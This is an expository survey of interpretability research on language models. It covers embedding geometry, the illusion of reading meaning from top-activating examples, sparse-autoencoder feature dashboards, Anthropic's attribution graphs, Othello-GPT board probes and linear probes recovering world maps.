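In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), Lee, Weber and colleagues, again including Viégas and Wattenberg, compared models of different sizes within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They studied fixed token embeddings rather than context embeddings. For each model, they computed the similarity between every pair of 20,000 tokens, then correlated these similarities across models. This method uses no drawings or trained probes, and it works even when the models have different numbers of dimensions.

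The correlations were high within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but low for Gemma 2. Some of the larger Llama models use separate vectors for reading and predicting tokens, and only their vectors for predicting matched. The neighbourhoods of individual tokens were also similar across models. To measure how complex a neighbourhood is, Lee and colleagues took a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours in a GPT-2 model and counted the PCA directions needed to capture 95% of their variance. The neighbourhood of "police", which included "cops" and "NYPD", needed 577 directions. That of the word fragment "oit", whose neighbours had no obvious connection, needed 635. Random vectors needed about 605.

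Lee and colleagues then used the match to change models' behaviour. A steering vector is a direction that makes a certain behaviour more likely when added to a model's activations. They fitted a linear map between the token vectors of two models and used it to carry steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version. For behaviours such as refusal and flattery, the transferred vectors mostly had effects similar to those of the 8B model's own vectors. The shared geometry therefore affects what the models do, at least within a family whose members use the same tokens and probably much of the same training data.

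*Invariant Atoms* (2026) examines how context affects such geometry in seven language models. It describes meanings with a set of directions shared by all inputs. The description improved when context could change the strength of each direction, but the reconstruction of meaning collapsed when context could change the directions themselves more freely. The paper concludes that these models reuse directions of meaning across texts, while context determines how much each one matters.

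## Feature dashboards and attribution graphs

A feature dashboard starts from a unit of the network, whereas the Google tool for exploring BERT started from a word and plotted where the model placed it. The simplest kind of dashboard lists the passages in a collection of text that activate the unit most. These passages often share an obvious theme, which makes it tempting to name the unit after that theme.

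### One unit, several meanings

The theme can depend on the collection. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT-base. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, the researchers kept one vector of 768 numbers from the final layer and treated each coordinate as a unit.

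In the same model, the sentences that most activated unit 221 differed by dataset. Among the Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with dates and described events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket.

To find out how common this was, the researchers showed lists of ten sentences to pairs of annotators. Each list held the top sentences for a unit, the top sentences along a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew the source of the text but not whether a list was random.

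| How the ten sentences were chosen | Lists | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Farthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. The result for random directions is an even bigger problem for interpreting units from their top examples. There is no reason to think that BERT uses a random direction for anything in particular, yet its top sentences looked as meaningful as a unit's. A clear theme in a list of top examples is therefore very weak evidence that the network uses that direction to represent the theme.

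### Why random directions look meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is geometric. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to come from a few tight clusters, each with its own topic. The four sources also occupy different regions of the space, and a linear classifier could easily tell most of them apart. Each source therefore has different clusters at its outer edge.

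As a two-dimensional example, suppose the Quora questions about songs cluster near (5, 4) and those about diets near (1, 3), while the Wikipedia sentences about battles cluster near (5, −4) and those about rivers near (1, −3). Sorting by the first coordinate puts songs at the top for Quora and battles at the top for Wikipedia, although the two topics have nothing in common here except a large first coordinate.

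The paper distinguishes three ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common everywhere in the space.
- A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one source occupies.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction of its own.

Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that people who read top examples mostly notice local concepts. In lists with a pattern, the sentences were about as similar to one another as near neighbours are, and more similar than in lists without a pattern. They acknowledge that this measurement can't separate local concepts from global ones, but a global concept would not change from one source to the next.

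They did find signs of global directions. For each unit, they divided the sentences into five bands by activation and counted how often common tokens appeared in each band. A token's count would rise or fall steadily across the bands 1.7% of the time by chance. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of unit-token pairs showed this pattern, and 1.9% showed it in all four sources, which would almost never happen by chance. The most frequent of these tokens included "can", "is" and "was", and someone reading ten sentences would hardly notice a gradual change in the frequency of such words.

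Unusual sentences made the illusion worse. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the lists of 56 units. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10%. They advise testing any interpretation on several datasets.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

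Language models also have polysemantic units, which respond to several things. In a small language model that Anthropic studied, one unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have units by giving each feature its own direction, which works when only a few features are active at once.

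Sparse autoencoders try to recover the features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained them on a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP units. The autoencoder approximates an activation *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*)*d*ᵢ, with *f*ᵢ(*x*) = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ).

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is its strength. The autoencoder learns the vectors *w*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ and the constants *b* and *c*ᵢ. Training reduces the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total strength. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero.

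Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). In this example, each *w*ᵢ equals *d*ᵢ and the constants are zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, then *x* = (1, 0). The dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into the correct strengths 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, then *x* = (0.5, 0.87). The dot products are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the autoencoder recovers both features at only half their strength. The scheme therefore works well only when features rarely occur together.

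### The dashboard, element by element

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features and focused on one with 4,096. They published a dashboard for every feature. The dashboard for a feature that responds to Arabic script shows what each of its parts contributes.

The text examples cover the full range of activation levels, and a histogram shows how often each level occurs. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training text but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. That share is 98% among tokens where the feature is strongly active and 25% where it is barely active. Someone who saw only the top examples would overestimate how specific the feature is to Arabic script.

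Another part of the dashboard lists the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. The researchers calculated these effects by multiplying the feature's direction by the weights that lead from the MLP to the output scores. Arabic characters gained the most and stood apart from the other tokens. The autoencoder's training does not use the model's output, so this result is a check on the label that is independent of the text examples.

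The dashboard also shows the effect of ablating the feature. The researchers removed the feature, ran the rest of the model again and underlined each token whose probability changed, using one colour for tokens the feature had made more likely and another for those it had made less likely. In one passage, removing the Arabic feature made every Arabic token less likely and a full stop more likely. In a separate test, they fixed features at high values while the model generated text, and reported that the text matched the features' labels.

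A UMAP plot places features with similar directions near one another. Distances in UMAP plots are unreliable, but the clusters helped the researchers see how a broad feature splits when the autoencoder has more features. The autoencoder with 512 features had one feature for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, while the one with 4,096 had three. One activated more on letters and another more on digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. When the researchers decoded them, the strings that most activated the third feature contained readable text, unlike the top strings for the other two.

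A second interface shows all the features active on a passage, which helps explain the gaps in a single feature's dashboard. For example, the Arabic feature is inactive on the prefix "al-", but another Arabic feature is active there.

### How far the dashboards answer the illusion

The examples above are among the easiest to interpret. To assess typical features, one of the researchers scored features and units without knowing which were which, using examples from 11 evenly spaced levels of activation. The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for units, which means he could not form a hypothesis about the typical unit. In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude used a description of each feature or unit to predict which tokens it should make more likely. The predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for units, compared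 with 50% for guessing.

These tests are much harder to pass than a reading of ten top sentences, because a label must also fit weak activations and effects on the output. The researchers also trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. It found many features for single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of the rest, so the text alone does not explain the themes in the original model's features. The examples came from one collection, although a large and varied one, so a label could fail on other kinds of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues' advice to use several datasets still applies.

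The features also leave part of the layer unexplained. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's approximation, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. With 131,072 features it kept 94.5%. Neel Nanda, then outside Anthropic, repeated the work on another one-layer model and also found that many features were interpretable. But more than half of his features were almost never active, and nearly all of these responded to the same direction, which he could not interpret.

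### Building an attribution graph

A dashboard describes a single feature in isolation, while an attribution graph shows how features combine to produce a model's answer to a particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average.

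Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. In the 18-layer case, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers had chosen prompts that the original answered correctly but without great confidence. Because a model that differs half the time is a poor stand-in, they add the transcoder's errors back in for each prompt and fix the attention patterns and normalization (a rescaling step) at their original values. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but may compute it differently.

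Each node of the graph is an active feature at one token position, a token of the prompt, an error or a possible output token. An edge from node *s* to node *t* has the value

*A*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ,

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the combined weight of all the direct paths from *s* to *t*. If a feature has activation 3 and the weight is 0.5, the edge has the value 1.5. The edges into a feature add up to its total input before its threshold, so edges of 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3 give an input of 2.

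Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges in an attribution graph. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, either directly or through other nodes. It typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, and a more cautious setting left 236.

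The user explores the resulting graph in an interactive interface. Clicking on a node opens its dashboard and shows which nodes it receives input from and sends output to. The user can copy interesting nodes into a smaller graph and group those with related roles into a "supernode". Three features for the word "digital", for example, might form one group because only the letter D matters for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed, so the simplified diagrams in their articles depend on manual choices.

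### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers read the features' dashboards and sorted the features into groups such as "Dallas" and "say a capital". In the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas" and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both activate "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, so the two-step route is only part of the explanation.

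They then set each group of features in the original model to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals.

For a stricter test, they took the California features from a prompt about Oakland and activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model might have stopped it from saying "Austin", but would be very unlikely to make it name the capital of California. Similar swaps worked with places other than US states, although some needed a larger change.

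The researchers fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects, which makes the success harder to dismiss. But some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. The intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer. These changes support the two-step route for this prompt, but they do not show how often the model uses it.

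Another graph traced how Haiku continued a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The second line ended in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before that line began. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word. When they suppressed those features and added one for "green", the prediction for the last word changed, but only when they did this at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

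### Addition and the wrong labels

People can misread a dashboard even when it shows the full range of activations. Ameisen and colleagues found this by studying the addition of two numbers from 0 to 99. The task has 10,000 possible inputs, so a 100-by-100 grid can show a feature's activation on all of them, much as a heatmap in TensorFlow Playground shows a unit's whole function.

For 36 + 59, the graph had separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer, which combined to give 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The separate routes are therefore well supported, but this explanation of how suppression changes the last digit is not.

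The grids also showed that the researchers had mislabelled many features when working from text examples alone. They had taken one feature to mean that the sum ends in 5, but it responded specifically to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Features for subjects such as refusal have no complete grid to check against, and Ameisen and colleagues expect the labels for those features to be worse.

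### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. One reason for the failures is reconstruction error, which averaged about 11.5% for the 18-layer model's largest transcoder and 21.7% for Haiku's. The errors matter most on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

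The graphs also take attention patterns as given. When Haiku was asked to choose the year World War II ended, it picked option B, 1945. The graph linked this choice to a feature active on the correct option but did not show how the model had identified that option as correct. Kamath and colleagues' method addresses this gap by explaining attention scores through pairs of features. They wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research, that the method had confirmed some of the earlier hypotheses and revealed unexpected mechanisms, though many questions about attention remained open.

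Even an accurate transcoder may compute its outputs differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in both. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. A graph is thus a fairly good guide to which experiments to run, especially for nearby effects, but a much weaker guide to effects many layers later.

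Groups with the same label can also contain different features in different graphs. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all 12. Someone who finds a box labelled "say during" in two graphs therefore can't assume that the model used the same mechanism in both.

Reading the graphs is also slow. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, which proposes a way to speed it up, cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse one prompt.

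### Neuronpedia and a replication on GPT-2

Researchers outside Anthropic can now use these methods on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library, with an interactive interface on Neuronpedia. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which can find and display attribution graphs and intervene on their features. People can build graphs on the website without programming. Besides its HeadVis pages, Neuronpedia has tools for steering models with features and for evaluating sparse autoencoders.

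Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* includes a graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The graph uses a separate transcoder for each layer, so it is not a direct copy of Anthropic's analysis. When Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder types on their own 18-layer model, the average path from prompt to answer was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders. Longer paths take more work to follow, but merging several steps into one can hide interactions that the model uses.

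The interpretability company Goodfire built its own cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, with 589,824 features. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests it on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 11. Earlier research had found units in this model that make later years more likely and earlier ones less likely, so Goodfire could compare its results with a known mechanism.

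Goodfire selected influential features from the graph of this prompt. It then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and drew a heatmap of the end years that each feature promotes. If a feature compares the end year with the starting year, the boundary between promoted and suppressed years should move as the starting year changes.

The feature with the strongest effect on the answer "18" seemed to fit the task when Goodfire read its top text examples, because it was active just before the later years in a passage, including one in Roman numerals. But its heatmap showed that it mainly promoted end years above 60, largely regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another feature affected the output only when the starting year was 11, although its text examples contained many other numbers. A third, also among the more influential,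 promoted small numbers, which is the wrong direction for this task.

Goodfire concludes that the method finds relevant and interpretable features without much manual work, but that together these features are less tidy than the units in the earlier research. It suggests that the heatmaps may mislead because they measure each feature alone, while the comparison may depend on several features acting together. Choosing features from a single prompt may also have included some outside the mechanism. Ablating the features together, across all the starting years, would show whether GPT-2 relies on them to avoid impossible dates.

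## Board positions inside Othello-GPT

Nobody has a complete list of what the features in a language model should stand for, so labels on a feature dashboard are hard to check. In a board game, the rules determine the correct position after every move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), a group that included Viégas and Wattenberg, trained a small transformer only on lists of Othello moves, then searched its activations for the board. They wanted to know whether a model trained to continue sequences develops a "world model", meaning an understandable model of the process that produces the sequences. In this case, the world is the Othello board. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had used only a transformer's predicted moves to judge whether it kept track of a chess position.

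### A game written as a list of squares

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. The game starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and black moves first. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. For example, if a row contains an empty square, two white discs and a black disc, in that order, black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black.

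The training data lists only the squares played, not the colours or the discs that change, so working out a position requires the whole list. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its 60 tokens stand for the squares outside the centre, and their embeddings start out random, so nothing indicates which squares are neighbours.

Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The move that the championship version rated most likely was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the random-game version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

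To test whether the network had memorized games, the researchers trained it again without any game that starts on C5, one of black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. On games it had never seen, the new network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.02% of the time. Memorization therefore can't explain the accuracy, though the network could still rely on rules of thumb that work in most positions.

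### Reading the board with probes

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the residual stream whether each square was black, white or empty. They compared linear probes with nonlinear ones, which have a hidden layer. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
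| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

If the nonlinear probe could work out the board by itself, it should have done much better on the untrained network, which also carries some information about the moves. Most of the probe's accuracy on the trained networks must therefore come from what those networks learned.

The linear probe's error rate of 20% is not much better than guessing the colours of the discs. After 30 moves there are 34 discs and 30 empty squares. Someone who knows only which squares are occupied, and guesses the colours at random, gets on average 30 + 17 = 47 of the 64 squares right, an error rate of 27%. A linear probe can easily find the occupied squares, because they are the four in the centre and those in the list of moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, makes a similar comparison for four well-known probing studies, including one on Othello, by measuring what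 the input text alone predicts. Some of the studies' claims hold, but the text largely explains others.

Li and colleagues also used PCA to plot the weight vector of each square's probe, and joined neighbouring squares with lines. For the trained networks, the plot resembled a bent board. However, a jumbled version of the board also appeared for the untrained network, so the resemblance is only partly a result of training.

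### Editing one square

To find out whether Othello-GPT uses this information, the researchers changed it. They chose a square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white, and adjusted the activation *x* until the nonlinear probe read the changed board:

*x* ← *x* − α∇*L*(*x*)

Here *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the target board, and α is the step size. The method resembles activation maximization, except that it adjusts an activation rather than pixels. The edits start at the fourth layer and are repeated at every later one, because later layers also receive information from before the edit. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the square's old colour, but further edits made the change last.

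If the changed board allows *N* moves, these should be the network's *N* most likely predictions. Suppose the legal moves are C3, D2 and E6, and the top three predictions are C3, D2 and F5. The network has made two errors because it included F5 and left out E6. The researchers tested 1,000 boards that can occur in a game and 1,000 that no legal game can reach.

| Boards | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
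|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Errors come in pairs, since each wrong move in the top *N* takes the place of a right one. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means at least 94% of the reachable boards had none, and an average of 0.06 means at least 97% of the unreachable boards had none.

This is strong evidence that the network uses its internal representation of the board. The researchers chose each edit only to change the probe's reading of a square, without considering legal moves. General damage to the activations would be unlikely to produce exactly the moves that the rules allow on the new board. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, so they don't merely switch the network to a different memorized game.

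### Latent saliency maps

Li and colleagues used the same edits to draw latent saliency maps, which show how much each square contributes to a predicted move. They recorded the probability of the move, changed one square's state inside the network and measured how far the probability fell. They repeated this for every square and coloured each one by the size of the fall. The colours therefore show the effects of interventions, unlike the lines in an attention view.

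In the network trained on random games, the strongly coloured squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares were coloured too. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, since experts consider the whole board. However, the nonlinear probe misclassified almost one square in ten in that network, so the edits may also have been less precise.

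The maps can miss squares that matter. In the earlier row (an empty square, two white discs, then a black disc), black's move depends on the nearer white disc and the black one. If the farther white disc turns black, the move still traps the nearer one and stays legal, so the map shows no effect for that square. Similarly, a move that traps discs in two directions stays legal if it no longer traps any in one of them. A square that shows no effect may be irrelevant, or other squares may make the move legal without it.

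### "Mine" and "yours"

Because the linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". Less than a year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that this conclusion depended on how the discs were labelled. They examined the network trained on random games and labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours").

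| Probe | Labels | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The difference comes from the XOR problem that a single unit in TensorFlow Playground can't solve. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when the product *mt* is 1 and white when it is −1. A nonlinear probe can therefore tell the two colours apart, but a linear probe can't, even if the network represents *m* and *t* perfectly.

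The same change of labels would also change what a plot shows. Suppose someone plots activations from many games along the network's "mine" direction for one square and colours each point by whether the disc is black or white. Both colours would appear at both ends, and the viewer might conclude that the direction has nothing to do with the disc. Colouring the same points by "mine" and "yours" would show two separate groups. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white seem natural to a person looking at the board, but the rules treat the two players alike, and the network predicts moves for both.

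The new labels also made editing simpler. Adding the probe's "mine" vector to the residual stream at every layer changed a disc from "yours" to "mine". This edit left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 with no edit. Removing a disc with the "empty" vector left an average of 0.02 errors.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found more structure by changing the form of the probe. A linear probe has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and state. Their probe learns one vector *r* for each square and one vector *f* for each state, and computes a matrix *B* from the activation. The score for a square being in a given state is *r*ᵀ*Bf*. When the square vectors had 52 numbers and the state vectors had two, this probe matched the linear probe's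 99% accuracy with 42% fewer parameters. In a three-dimensional plot, the square vectors lay on a saddle-shaped surface that followed the board's rows and columns.

That smaller number of parameters is evidence that the 192 directions share structure. But edits based on either probe left almost no errors, so they do not show which description is closer to how the network works. The saddle plots the probe's weights, and a linear probe has no separate square vectors to plot.

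### One board or many local rules

Even if Othello-GPT represents the board, it may not compute it in an orderly way. Researchers who analyzed the network in 2024 concluded that it probably relies on a large collection of local rules. For example, one unit responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". It does this even when one of those discs is "mine", and later layers have to correct the error. The rule also applies only there, so the network needs other units for the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

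*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automates the search for such rules by fitting a decision tree to predict each unit's activation from the board state. Units that detect whether a move would trap a line of discs are concentrated in the fifth and sixth layers.

Local rules are consistent with the editing results, because the network could use them both to build its representation of the board and to choose moves from it. They do make it less likely that the network has learned Othello's rules in a general form. A person can follow a game by updating the board after each move, but a transformer with eight layers can't carry out 60 updates in sequence, so it has to combine evidence from the whole list of moves at once.

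The network can also predict legal moves without first computing the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probe read the whole board correctly with the first at which the legal moves were correct. From around move 30, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a simpler method may be enough. Yet editing the board representation still worked in these positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms, or that it makes a rough prediction early and uses the board to refine it.

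In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) argue that a world model should also include the rules for how the board changes. They found that the network trained on random games mostly follows these rules, but the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. They also describe earlier work by Vafa and others, in which the championship network predicted different moves for the same board depending on the order of play. Replacing even a small share of the moves in its games with other legal ones led it to produce mostly invalid games. The evidence for a board model is therefore much stronger for the network trained on random games.

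### The inductive-bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for a world model by studying how a network generalizes from a small amount of new data. It defines a world model as a set of states and a mapping that assigns each input to one of them. In Othello, the inputs are lists of moves and the states are boards, so two lists that lead to the same board share a state. A network that has learned this model should use the board when it generalizes.

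Their inductive-bias probe gives each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trains the network further on 100 examples. It repeats this with 100 sets of labels and compares the network's predictions for other lists of moves. One score measures whether lists that lead to the same board get the same prediction, and a second measures whether lists that lead to different boards get different predictions often enough. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

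| Transformer | Same board, same prediction | Different boards, different predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on Othello | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Training on Othello left the first score unchanged and lowered the second. In four other kinds of network, it raised the first score but lowered the second. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks were especially likely to confuse different boards that had the same legal moves. When networks were trained to output the whole board, the boards they produced were often wrong in places but still allowed the right moves. Vafa and colleagues infer that the networks recover "enough of" the board to predict the next move.

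This is a reasonable account of what the original training rewards, but it does not refute the editing experiments. Those test what information a finished network uses to predict moves, while the inductive-bias probe tests what it learns from new labels. A network could represent every square accurately and still score badly on the probe, because two boards that differ by one disc would have similar activations, and after only 100 examples the network might well give both the same label. The networks tested with the probe also differ from Othello-GPT, since their top predictions were legal only about 90% of the time. The scores still have practical value, because networks that scored better also learned new tasks better, such as predicting which colour has more discs.

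In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, all from the original Othello-GPT team, set out criteria for a world model. They require a simple function, such as a linear probe, that recovers a simplified state of the world from the network's activations. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function can recover that state from the input, and as "emergent" only if none can recover it from the output. It is "causal" if it helps determine some aspect of the output. Othello-GPT's record of empty squares is not learned in this sense, because a linear function of the moves gives the same information, but its record of who owns each disc can be. They do not require the network to predict the effects of actions, and they accept that Othello-GPT combines a world model with "brittle heuristics".

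### Other networks, altered rules and chess

The linear result extends beyond one network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" works even on a single-layer transformer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Llama 2, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. They conclude that the models learn the board's layout, which, like the original claim, is a claim about representation.

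Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, also use "world model" to mean an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state, rather than a system that predicts the effects of actions. They trained single networks on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. For this variant, editing the network's representation of the board with vectors from probes trained on ordinary Othello worked almost as well as using vectors from probes trained on the variant, so the network uses much of the same representation for both games.

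In another experiment, the second game had the same rules but a scrambled vocabulary, so the token for one square now stood for another. The probe directions for the two games appeared unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.03. After the researchers rotated one set to fit the other, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions fitted the same way. Plots of the two sets on the same axes could therefore look very different even though the representation was the same. The researchers then applied a single rotation, fitted to the activations, while the network processed an ordinary game. At every layer except the last, this made the network predict the corresponding moves in the scrambled game almost perfectly.

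Chess has more complicated rules than Othello. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a model on records of real chess games, one character at a time. Linear probes recovered the board from the model's activations, and editing those activations changed the board that the model used. Besides the position, the model learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps predict their next moves. Karvonen derived a vector for skill and added it to the activations, which raised the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times.

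## Maps and other shapes in language model activations

Othello-GPT learned only from the moves of one board game, but researchers have also found familiar shapes in the activations of general language models, which learn from text about nearly everything. These shapes include a map of the world, a grid and a circle.

### A world map from Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, drew a recognizable map of the world from the activations of Llama-2-70B, a language model trained only on text. They ran the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places through the model and stored the residual stream *x* at the last token of each name. A linear probe then predicted each place's coordinates:

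latitude ≈ *w*₁ · *x* and longitude ≈ *w*₂ · *x*

The map comes from a probe whose vectors *w*₁ and *w*₂ were trained to fit the true coordinates of some of the places, and it shows the probe's predictions for the others. PCA, which uses no coordinates, gave a different picture of the same activations, in which the first several components grouped places by type.

The probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it was not trained on. The figure was 86% for a separate set of places in the United States and 36% for New York City. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when newspaper headlines appeared.

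Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could produce a world map even if the model's activations encoded only which country each place is in. Suppose the activations have one direction per country. The probe can assign a latitude of 47 to the direction for France, 0 to the direction for Kenya, and so on. Every French town would land in the middle of France, and the result would still look roughly like a world map.

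To test for this, they trained probes without any places from one country and then used them to predict the coordinates of that country's places. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to the true location. A score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out of training. For boroughs of New York it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance. The probes tended to put missing countries in the right direction from the centre of the map but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, because features for larger regions could produce the same result. A feature for Scandinavia, for instance, would put Norway near Sweden.

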